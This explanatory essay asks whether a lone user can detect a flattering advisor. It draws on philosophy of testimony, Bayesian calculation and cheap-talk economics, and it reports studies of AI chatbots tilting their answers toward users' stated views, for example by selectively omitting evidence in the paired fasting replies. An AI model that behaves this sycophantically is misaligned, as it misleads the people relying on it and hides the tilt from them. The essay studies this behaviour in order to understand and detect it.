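# Can a single user detect a flattering advisor from the conversation alone?

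## What is being asked, and what counts as the conversation

People often ask for advice they cannot fully check. A patient asks a doctor about a treatment, an investor asks a broker about a stock, and many people now ask chatbots such questions. Some advisors lean toward whatever the person asking already believes. This is flattery in a human advisor, and AI researchers call the same tendency sycophancy. Someone who can compare the advisor's answers with the facts, or with what the advisor tells other people, can detect it fairly easily. Detection is harder for a single user who has only the advisor's words and must decide whether its agreement is evidence that she is right. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have given at least four answers to whether she can tell: she cannot, she can if she probes, she can for some kinds of claim, and she could but seldom does.

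In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) illustrate the problem with one question about intermittent fasting, asked in two conversations. In the first, the user asks what the evidence shows and adds that there seems to be a lot of science behind fasting. The chatbot replies that she is right and that studies have found clear benefits for weight and metabolism. In the second, the user asks the same question but adds that, from what she has read, fasting is mostly a fad and no better than ordinary dieting. The chatbot replies that she is right to be skeptical, because studies that compare fasting with ordinary calorie restriction find no clear advantage. Both replies add that research on long-term effects continues.

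Every sentence in both replies could be true, since fasting could help people lose weight and still do no better than any other diet. The first reply leaves out the comparison with ordinary dieting, and the second leaves out the benefits. Anyone who compared the two conversations would see that the answer followed the hint. But each user sees only her own conversation, where she gets a measured, hedged reply that agrees with her, and an honest advisor who agreed with her might have written the same thing.

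### Flattery, politeness, error and lying

A flatterer is an advisor whose answers move further toward what the user believes or wants to hear than the evidence warrants. Cheng and Reshidi define this precisely for numerical answers. Let *t* be the distance from the user's starting estimate to the advisor's own best estimate, and *r*(*t*) the distance from her starting estimate to the answer the advisor gives. The answer is sycophantic when |*r*(*t*)| < |*t*| and exaggerated when |*r*(*t*)| > |*t*|. If she thinks a diet will take off two kilograms and the advisor's best estimate is six, then an answer of four is sycophantic, eight is exaggerated, and six is honest.

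The definition includes the clause about evidence because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. A patient who suspects her new soap caused the rash knows something about the timing, and a good doctor should move toward her view. Atwell and colleagues therefore count as sycophancy only the part of the shift that goes beyond what a rational agent would make on the same evidence (reviewed in Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*). This definition is sensible, but applying it requires working out how far a rational agent would have shifted.

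In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne reports that Raphaël Raux, Rui Zuo and Sinan Aral at MIT distinguish "numerical" sycophancy, in which the substance of an answer moves toward the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattering or reassuring language. An advisor can open with praise and still give an unwelcome number, or it can move the number toward the user's belief in a flat, clinical tone, with nothing in the wording to alert her.

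Flattery differs from ordinary error, which does not depend on who is asking. An advisor who is mistaken about fasting gives the enthusiast and the skeptic the same wrong answer. Lying requires the speaker to say something it believes is false, which a flatterer need not do. A factual flatterer says only true things and selects the ones that support the user's view, as both fasting replies may do. Flattery also does not require a motive. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output and assume nothing about intent, since most studies have no way to observe it.

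Researchers disagree about which behaviors count as sycophancy. Of the 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less when rating 24 behaviors on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean that any one expert could stand in for all the others. They rated abandoning a correct answer under pushback as the most sycophantic behavior. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average, and deferential language only 0.21. Benchmarks that measure different behaviors can also rank the same model differently. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way on facts, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and the acceptance of a user's framing in personal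 advice, ranks Gemini as the least. The definition above is closer to what SycEval measures. It covers what an advisor asserts and what it leaves out, and it ignores tone.

### Two things to detect

A suspicious user may want to know whether the advisor tilts toward her, which depends on how its answers change with what she says. Or she may want to know whether this particular answer about fasting is wrong. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. At least one of the two fasting users may have had a sound opinion to begin with, in which case the chatbot that agreed with her was both flattering and correct.

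A small calculation shows how much the questions differ. Suppose the user answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. An honest advisor is right 80% of the time, whether or not the user is right. A flatterer always agrees with her. She has no idea which kind she has, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the advisor agrees with her.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of an observation. It multiplies the odds she started with by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. A flatterer agrees with certainty. An honest advisor agrees when both are right (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4) or both are wrong (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), so half the time in all. Hence

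$$\frac{P(\text{flatterer}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{agrees})}=\frac{1/2}{1/2}\times\frac{1}{1/2}=2.$$

Odds of two to one equal a probability of 2/3, so one agreement raises the chance that she is talking to a flatterer from 1/2 to 2/3.

If a user puts 100 questions to an honest advisor and 100 to a flatterer, the honest one agrees with her 50 times, and she is right in 40 of those. The flatterer agrees all 100 times, and she is right in 50. If she can't tell which advisor she has, agreement means she is right in 90 cases out of 150, or 60%. If she knew the advisor was honest, the figure would be 80%. She is right 50% of the time without advice, so her uncertainty about the advisor reduces the gain from its agreement by two thirds, from 30 percentage points to 10.

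Suppose next that the advisor agrees with her on five separate questions in a row. The odds that it is a flatterer double each time and reach 32 to 1, so she can be about 97% sure that it is one. But her chance of being right on any one of the five has fallen to about 51%, so she has learned almost nothing about whether her answers are right. Proof of flattery would put that chance back at 50%, where it was before she asked, so it would not show that she was wrong.

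### Three readings of "only the conversation"

In that calculation the user only listens, which is the strictest reading of the condition. She asks her question and looks for signs of flattery in the reply, such as an eager "you're right" or the absence of any opposing argument.

On a more generous reading, she may also choose what to say. She can hold back her opinion, state the opposite of what she thinks, object to a reply she believes, or ask for the best case against her. All of her evidence still comes from the advisor, but she can now see how its answers change with her words. Tilt concerns that change, which is why the fasting example needs two prompts to be persuasive.

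On the most generous reading, the user can probe the advisor and also draw on what she already knows. A nurse can ask about a dosage she gives every day and see whether the advisor keeps to the right figure when she pretends to doubt it. This still counts as the conversation alone because she consults nobody, even though she learned the dosage elsewhere. But she can run this test only on subjects where she needs no advice, and must then assume that the advisor behaves the same way on subjects where she does. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding by Çelebi and colleagues that casts doubt on this assumption. Models adopted a wrong answer from a self-declared expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

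Much of the disagreement about detection comes from people reading the question differently. A philosopher who denies that a listener can detect flattery and an engineer who finds it in an afternoon with a list of paired prompts need not be contradicting each other.

A fresh chat with the same model is a borderline case, but it belongs inside the conversation, as a way of probing the model rather than as a second opinion. A user cannot ask a human advisor the same question twice from a clean start, because the advisor remembers what she said before. With a chatbot she can, provided that no memory feature carries her earlier views across. The new chat is still not an independent source, because the same trained network produces both sets of answers, with the same gaps and the same lean. Getting the same answer twice is therefore weak evidence that the answer is true, since both chats would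 probably share the mistake. But if she states opposite opinions in the two chats and gets opposite answers, that is good evidence that her opinions are tilting the answers.

### How likely is a chatbot to flatter?

The calculation assumed even odds, but a user of a real chatbot can start from a better estimate, because there are reasons to expect some tilt toward agreement. Developers train chatbots partly by having people choose between pairs of answers, then making the preferred kind more likely. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training rewards agreement along with accuracy. Ratings from ordinary users have the same effect, and OpenAI partly blamed them for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of the experts named training on human preferences as the primary cause. Cheng and Reshidi describe another mechanism, which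 doesn't depend on rewarding agreement. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable can do best by keeping answers close to what the user already thinks.

The broadest current measurement comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They wrote opening messages for 30 decisions, each in two versions that leaned opposite ways, and sent all 60 messages to each of 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Another language model counted the considerations in each reply for and against the user's leaning. The paired versions make this a measure of tilt toward the user, because a model with a fixed opinion would support one user and oppose the other, and its points would roughly balance over the pair. All 102 models gave more supporting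 than opposing considerations. In full conversations with Conlon and Schwardmann's own chatbot, supporting points outnumbered opposing ones by 63%, though about three quarters of the models on the market tilted less than that chatbot did.

They found no significant trend since 2024. A Russian news article, Gubailovsky's *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, describes a Stanford study that suggests otherwise and lists agreeing with users among three weaknesses that have grown. Given how differently SycEval and ELEPHANT rank the same model, the two results may come from measuring different things.

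Human advisors flatter too, but apparently less than AI models do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Developers' own figures look milder. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people sought personal guidance. Its automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of them, with much higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%) (quoted in Willison 2026). The company also reports that Opus 4.7's rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, describes sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6 and excessively discouraging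 replies as slightly more common. The 9% probably measures visible flattery, since the classifier checked for signs such as a failure to push back or excessive praise, and it had only one version of each conversation to assess. Either of the fasting replies could have passed, because the fault is visible only when the two are compared.

Real flattery is also harder to detect because its tilt is much weaker than that of a flatterer who always agrees. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark in which users state a view along with the question. The model agreed with them 71.7% of the time with no special instructions, and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. If the instructed version is the honest advisor and the ordinary one is the flatterer, the likelihood ratio of an agreement is only about 1.3. Starting from even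 odds, one agreement raises the probability that the user is talking to the flatterer to 57%. If the questions are independent, she needs nine agreements in a row before the odds pass ten to one, compared with four in the earlier example. A single "no" is also weaker evidence of honesty. It ruled out the flatterer in the earlier example, who always agreed, but here it still leaves a 39% chance that she is talking to the flatterer.

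## The case for no, from the philosophy of testimony

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its news is true. He learns nothing new from the second copy, because one press printed them all. Wittgenstein is writing about memory. Someone who is unsure when a train leaves might picture the timetable, but the picture can't confirm her memory unless something else shows that the picture is right. Justification "consists in appealing to something independent", in the line quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. A user who asks her advisor whether its last answer was sound is in much the same position as the man with his newspapers.

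### A gauge that checks itself

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel turned this worry into a problem for theories of knowledge. In his example, a driver named Roxanne has a working fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and has no reason to believe that it works or that it doesn't. One morning the gauge reads "full", and Roxanne concludes that the tank is full. She now believes both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, so she also concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day, whatever the reading. After ten days she counts ten correct readings out of ten and decides that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne would have counted ten correct readings from a broken gauge too, because she never looked in the tank.

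Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge is in fact reliable, so a reliabilist has to count each of her daily beliefs as justified and has trouble objecting to the conclusion. According to Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem also arises for any other theory on which a source can give someone good reason to believe things before she has good reason to think the source reliable.

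Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, considers ways such a theory could approve Roxanne's daily beliefs and still stop her before the conclusion, and finds problems with all of them. If she may believe that the tank is full, it is hard to forbid her to believe that the gauge was right, since that follows from two things she already accepts. The final step is just as hard to block, because a gauge that picked at random among five readings would be right ten days running only about once in ten million tries. Anyone who believes in the perfect record can hardly stay undecided about the gauge. Barnett concludes that Roxanne went wrong at the start, because she had no right to believe that the tank was full on the basis of an unchecked reading.

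She needn't ignore the reading, though. Barnett's rule is that her confidence in an answer should equal the source's expected reliability, which is the average of the reliabilities it might have, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is:

$$ER=\sum_{n} n\,P(\text{the source is right a fraction } n \text{ of the time}).$$

If a user thinks a source that answers yes-or-no questions is equally likely to be perfect or guessing, its expected reliability is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, so she should be 75% confident in each answer. After ten answers, she should still think it equally likely to be perfect or guessing, because a guessing source's answers would look the same to her.

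The rule needs an adjustment for flatterers: the user should place less trust in the answers she was hoping for. The rule assumes that a "yes" from the source is as trustworthy as a "no", which Barnett calls the neutrality condition, and a flatterer violates it. In the earlier example, with even odds between an honest advisor and one who always agrees, the expected reliability is 65%. An agreement is right only 60% of the time, but a disagreement is right 80% of the time, because only the honest advisor ever disagrees.

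Asking the advisor outright whether it is honest works no better. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. If a visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight, a knight and a knave will both say yes, so the visitor can't tell from a yes which of the two he has met.

To explain what is wrong with such inquiries, Titelbaum draws on the old idea that an investigation can't support a claim if it can't undermine it. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator has no good reason to believe the claim beforehand, knows that nothing she finds will give her good reason to reject it, and knows that she will end up with good reason to accept it if it is true. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows no-lose investigations, apart from some odd cases such as those involving memory loss.

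His example is a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester's stories are true, but the king has no reason to believe them, because a celibate jester would have told much the same stories. The fasting enthusiast in the earlier example unintentionally made a similar request. Her hint invited favorable evidence, and a flatterer would have supplied it whether or not the evidence as a whole was favorable.

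Banning this kind of reasoning altogether faces a serious objection. People can check their senses only by using them, so a rule that every source needs an outside guarantee seems to leave people knowing nothing. William Alston argued, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, that the track record of sense perception can justify trust in it, provided that nobody has to establish its reliability first. James Van Cleve went further, arguing that any theory that rules out bootstrapping ends in skepticism. Crispin Wright answers that people are entitled to rely on a few basic faculties, such as perception, without evidence. These arguments give little support for trusting a flattering advisor. A user can look into fasting, or into the chatbot, by other means, so she doesn't need to trust its answers without evidence, as Wright lets people trust their sight.

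### Whether trust needs a reason

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer needs reasons of her own to believe a speaker. David Hume thought she does, and held in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people believe witnesses because experience has shown them that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of observation and inference. Elizabeth Fricker defends a narrower version, in which a hearer needs grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, but need not show that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker also holds that the hearer should watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or incompetent.

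The opposing view is that trust is the default. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held that nature gives people both an inclination to tell the truth and a matching inclination to believe what others tell them. C. A. J. Coady argued that reductionism sets too high a standard, since nobody has personally checked enough reports to establish that testimony is reliable. Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, a person may accept anything that she understands and that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, doubts that Coady's point is decisive. A small child can see that adults are looking at the cat or the toy under the piano when they talk about it, which may give her decent early evidence that people talk about what they know.

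Reductionism comes close to implying that the answer is "no" for a user with one advisor and no other information. She starts the conversation with no grounds for trusting the advisor, and the arguments about bootstrapping imply that she can't gain any by believing its answers. She can follow Fricker's advice to watch for warning signs, but the measured replies about fasting contained none.

On the default view, the user may believe the first reply she gets until something defeats her entitlement. In Goldman's example, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. A user who has only the conversation can't check her advisor this way, but she may already know something about such advisors. If she knows that all 102 models in Conlon and Schwardmann's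 test leaned toward the user, she has a reason to discount agreement before the conversation starts. Under either view, she should then be about equally cautious. If she has never heard of sycophancy, Burge would permit her to believe the chatbot and Fricker would not. But Burge's permission doesn't help her detect flattery, because it applies equally to an honest advisor and to a flatterer she hasn't discovered.

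### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. His novice is better off than the lone user, who has no second expert to contradict the first.

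Agreement among many experts may be weak evidence. In Goldman's example, a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. Goldman proves this with Bayes' rule. A second person's agreement is evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman calls someone who is equally likely to agree either way a "non-discriminating reflector".

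The proof applies directly to flattery if the user takes the guru's place. What her advisor's agreement is worth to her depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{advisor agrees}\mid\text{she is right})}{P(\text{advisor agrees}\mid\text{she is wrong})}.$$

For the honest advisor in the earlier example, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. For the flatterer who always agrees, it is 1/1 = 1, so the flatterer's agreement gives her no new evidence. A flatterer who agreed 70% of the time when she was right and 70% of the time when she was wrong would be just as useless.

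Third-party appraisals reach a conversation only if the advisor reports them, and the user can't tell whether the advisor is reporting them truthfully. Grundmann observes in *Experts* that asking a supposed expert whether he is one doesn't help, because false and overconfident experts would also say yes. The user also has to learn about the advisor's interests and biases from outside the conversation. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows who funded a study can use those figures. A chatbot user may likewise know that the company behind it profits when she is pleased, but this gives her reason to be wary of every agreeable answer without helping her identify which ones are wrong.

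Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He points out that she can sometimes check them without being an expert, because a claim that is beyond her today can be obvious later. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car's owner can see whether it starts after a repair. In both cases the evidence comes from outside the conversation, after the advisor has spoken. It may also fail to show that the advice was sound. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, notes that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the car needed them.

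That leaves the arguments, the only one of the five that the user receives first-hand. Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a hearer reason to believe its conclusion. In direct justification, she gains good reason to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. In indirect justification, she can't judge the premises, but she infers from the way the experts argue that one of them knows more and is therefore probably right about the conclusion. His main example of an indirect sign is a debate in which one expert answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves points unanswered.

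Direct justification works poorly against a factual flatterer. The fasting enthusiast can follow the argument in the reply she receives and rightly accept its premises, but she can't see that it left out the comparison with ordinary dieting. Goldman counts ignorance of such undercutting facts among the novice's main handicaps, and a user who knew which facts to look for would need the advisor less.

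Indirect justification needs an opponent. The user can raise objections herself, but an expert can easily defeat a novice's objections, and a flatterer may give way to them. If she asks the advisor to argue against its own answer, the same source writes both sides. She could judge the advisor by its fluency instead, but Goldman treats fluency as a weak sign even among human experts, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. Grundmann gives dialectical performance no substantial weight, because a quack may do as well as a real expert or better.

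People ordinarily judge messages by criteria similar to those on Goldman's list. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares the list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people assess messages. Mercier finds that people consider the source's access to information, past performance and incentives, as well as the opinion of the majority. They also weigh the arguments and check whether the message fits what they already believe. In a conversation with one advisor, the user relies mostly on these last two checks. Flattery that repeats her own opinion automatically passes the second, because it fits what she already believes.

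### Would more evidence help a novice?

The conversation leaves out most of what Goldman's novice can use, and Levy argues that she couldn't use it properly anyway. To know whether agreement among experts means anything, she has to know whether they reached their views independently enough. But scientists depend on one another all the time, mostly for good reason. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and abandons whole lines of research because colleagues have. Telling healthy dependence from herding takes detailed knowledge of the field. Credentials are also hard for her to use, because people who reject a scientific consensus can usually find someone eminent to support them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to a campaign against one such consensus.

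Levy compares the novice who tries to settle these matters with an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who passes judgment outside his own field. If a trained scientist is unreliable there, an untrained reader should be at least as unreliable. Levy says people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a person with a university post, and someone who trusts a crank institute will trust its prizewinners just as conscientiously. Neither can use the criteria to check whether the original trust was sound.

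This is persuasive about long-running public disputes, such as the one over climate change, where well-funded campaigners work to obscure every sign a novice might use to choose between experts. Levy concedes that the criteria work in easier cases, such as a choice between two mechanics with different repair records. His argument also concerns which expert is right, whereas a user who wants to know whether her advisor flatters her has a narrower question. She needs no training in nutrition to see that the two fasting replies lean in opposite directions. So Levy gives her good reason to doubt that she can judge whether an answer is right, but much less reason to doubt that she could recognize a tilt.

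C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) describes fields that lack even the easier cases. In these fields, which he calls cognitive islands, only experts can recognize expertise. An island has no test that an outsider could apply, and no connection to another field that has one. Engineering is not an island, because anyone can see a bridge collapse. Moral and artistic judgment are more plausible examples. Someone choosing a moral advisor has to rely on her own moral sense. If that sense is poor, she will tend to choose badly, the advisor will confirm her errors, and she will choose the next advisor with even worse judgment. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He concludes that looking for good advice on such subjects is unusually risky, though he doesn't conclude that the search must fail.

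A flatterer adjusts its judgments to match the user's, so it seems wise to anyone who measures wisdom by her own opinions. This makes the trap worse, because she can fall into it without choosing badly. Relationships and spirituality seem to be islands, or close to it, meaning subjects where it takes expertise to recognize an expert. They were also the subjects with notably high rates of sycophancy in Anthropic's sample of conversations.

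### Evidence against a source

Suppose one of the man's copies of the newspaper reported that the government had fallen and another that it had survived. He couldn't tell which was true, but he would know that at least one was false without trusting either. This is the best reply to the case for "no". Roxanne's reasoning fails because she has to believe the gauge in order to vindicate it, but a user can catch an advisor in a contradiction without believing it. An advisor's statements can therefore be evidence against its honesty, even though they can't establish that it is honest.

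A contradiction alone doesn't prove flattery, since a careless advisor also contradicts itself. It is evidence of flattery only if the advisor's answer changed to follow the user's opinion. A confession would be weaker evidence than it appears. If the user accuses the advisor of merely agreeing with her, an honest advisor that had slipped might admit it, but a flatterer would also be inclined to agree.

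Grundmann makes a similar distinction for experts in general. Signs of dishonesty, bias or vested interest are reason enough not to follow a supposed expert, but their absence doesn't make expertise likely, since plenty of honest and impartial people know nothing about the subject. This is clearly right about competence, but the absence of such signs is some evidence of honesty when a dishonest source would have been more likely to show them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a telltale sign appears in 40% of conversations with flatterers and 5% of those with honest advisors. A user who starts from even odds and sees the sign should be 89% sure that she has a flatterer. If she doesn't see it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 in favor of honesty, and she should be 61% sure that the advisor is honest.

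Titelbaum's principle allows this modest gain because the advisor could have failed. The gain is small because most flatterers in the example pass too. If the sign appeared in 90% of conversations with flatterers, not seeing it would make the user about 90% sure that her advisor is honest. She can't change how often a flatterer shows the sign by only listening, but she can try to raise it through what she says, for instance by asking again while claiming to hold the opposite view.

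## The case for no, from the economics of cheap talk

An advisor can choose its words for their effect on the user, and a user who suspects this will discount what she hears. An advisor that expects the discount will choose different words. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied where this second-guessing ends. They call messages cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending them, they commit nobody to anything, and the listener can't verify them. Advice that a user can't check fits this description.

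### How a small bias spoils advice

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, set out the standard model. A sender knows some fact, and a receiver who doesn't know it has to act. Suppose an investor asks an advisor what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the advisor knows it. She wants the share she chooses, *a*, to be as close to *θ* as possible. He earns a little from the fund and would like her to choose *θ* + *b*, where *b* is his bias. Their payoffs are

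$$U_R=-(a-\theta)^2,\qquad U_S=-(a-\theta-b)^2.$$

Suppose *b* is 0.05, so he wants her to invest five percentage points more than is good for her, and she knows this. If she took his figures at face value, he would add five points to each. If she subtracted five points, he would add ten, and so on. She therefore can't rely on precise figures, but she can still learn something from rougher statements. An equilibrium is a way for him to choose messages and a way for her to respond such that neither could do better by changing alone. Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

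Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives the intervals. An investor who learns only that *θ* lies between two cutoffs does best to choose the midpoint. When *θ* falls exactly on a cutoff, the advisor must be indifferent between the midpoint below it and the midpoint above it, since otherwise he would also send the wrong message for some values of *θ* nearby. His ideal, *θ*ₙ + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which gives

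$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n=(\theta_n-\theta_{n-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.05 the difference is 0.2, so three intervals have lengths *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4. They must add up to 1, so *x* is about 0.13 and the cutoffs are at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth interval would not fit, because four would have a total length of more than 1.2. The advisor can convey "a little", "some" or "a lot", and she responds by investing about 7%, 30% or 73% of her savings.

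Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then about 13 percentage points, compared with 29 without advice. The advice helps, but her error is still more than twice the five points by which the advisor wants to move her. If he had simply added five points every time, she could have subtracted them and lost nothing. She loses accuracy because he is ready to adjust his advice to her discount.

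The messages also differ in precision. "A little" narrows the right share to a range of 13 points, while "a lot" narrows it only to a range of 53. This advisor always wants her to invest more than the right share, so he is most informative when he tells her to invest a little.

Even two intervals are possible only if *x* + (*x* + 4*b*) = 1 for some positive *x*, which requires a bias below 0.25. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which his messages carry no information and she ignores them. Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias. If she ignores whatever he says, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if he talks at random, she is right to ignore him.

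### An advisor that wants only approval

The fund's advisor is biased, but he still wants her to invest more when the fund is good than when it is bad, which is why he sometimes says "a little". A flatterer that wants only approval has no such reason to vary its advice, because it gains the same from a pleased user whether or not fasting works. Economists call such preferences state-independent, meaning that they don't depend on the facts.

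Sobel (2007) explains in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that a receiver can learn from what senders say only if senders who know different things also want different responses. Otherwise, they will all try to produce the same response. For example, sellers of good and bad goods both want the customer to think their goods are good, so the customer learns nothing when a seller says they are.

The same argument applies to a user who asks whether she is right. Suppose her approval rises with how confident the answer leaves her. If "you're right" leaves her more confident than "I have doubts", the flatterer will say "you're right" whatever the facts are. It would use both replies only if both got the same approval, but then both must leave her equally confident, so she learns nothing from either. How much the flatterer wants approval makes no difference, as long as it wants nothing else. A biased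 advisor, by contrast, becomes more informative as his bias shrinks.

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for reassurance between parties who don't trust each other. Both good and bad senders want the other side to cooperate, so cheap talk conveys no information about which kind is speaking. Messages convey some information if sending them reduces the sender's payoff even slightly, by different amounts for good and bad senders.

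Few real advisors care only about approval. Developers also reward chatbots for accuracy, which makes them more like the fund's advisor than like a pure flatterer. The case of the pure flatterer matters most when no rater can judge an answer's accuracy, because developers can then reward only approval.

### When a flatterer can be believed

The best-known exception involves comparisons. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, consider a seller with two products and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which product the customer takes. Each product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value of walking away. With no advice, she expects either product to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller tells her which product is better, she expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys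 two thirds of the time. She can believe him because praising one product means calling the other worse, and he gains nothing by naming the wrong one.

The result also covers advisors who have a favorite. Suppose every combination of the two qualities is a point in a square, and the advisor says which side of a line through the middle the truth is on. At most angles of the line, one of the two answers suits him better. But if the line turns through half a circle, the answers trade places and his preference reverses, so at some angle in between both must suit him equally, and he has no reason to lie. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the example of a news network that wants to play up two political scandals, one more than the other. Viewers raise their estimate only slightly when the network plays up its favorite scandal, but a good deal when it plays up the other.

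A writer learns nothing by asking a flattering reader whether her story is good, but she might learn something by asking which of two stories is better, if she hides which one she prefers. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that when an advisor's payoff is a weighted sum of the listener's estimates, the advisor can reveal almost everything except that sum. If the writer has ten stories and the reader gains equally from praising any of them, the reader could tell her how they compare, but not how good they are on average.

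Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that such an advisor can also earn belief by making its most self-serving message less reliable. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad, each equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is good. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first, and 0 if he passes neither.

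If the lawmaker trusted the think tank completely, it would always recommend the second reform. In the equilibrium that Lipnowski and Ravid construct, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. That recommendation is right exactly 75% of the time, so the lawmaker is indifferent about following it and does so half the time. The think tank expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to deviate. In Wolitzky's version, the good reform is worth 1/3 to the lawmaker and the bad one −1, so the advice gives him a third of the gain that honest advice would. All of that gain comes from recommendations of the first reform, which the think tank likes less.

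This exception needs a middle option that the advisor likes less than its favorite but more than silence. A user who only asks whether she is right doesn't offer one. It also helps if the advisor doesn't mind which way she moves. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns as much in trading fees when an investor sells as when she buys. He can credibly tell her whether her holdings should be above or below a certain level.

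These exceptions may be fragile. Wolitzky points out that they rely on an indifferent advisor basing what it says on the facts, although it doesn't care about them. If it has even a slight preference among the user's possible responses, it would seem to say whatever leads to the response it prefers. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that no informative equilibrium of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's kind survives slight uncertainty about what the advisor wants. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had argued that theirs survive some departures, for instance when the advisor has one of only a few possible sets of preferences and knows about a larger number of separate matters. A chatbot user rarely knows exactly which answers training has favored, so she can't rely heavily on either exception.

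People seem to reason roughly as these models predict. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh (2019), an expert recommended one of two actions to a listener, who could also choose neither. Both actions benefited the expert. When listeners knew that the expert favored one action, they partly discounted a recommendation for it and more often chose neither.

### When the user doesn't know the advisor's motives

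In all these models the user knows the advisor's motives from the start, so she doesn't have to work out whether it is a flatterer. But knowing about the bias doesn't let her recover the information it destroys. Models of reputation are closer to the situation in question, because the user is unsure which kind of advisor she has and learns from what it says over time.

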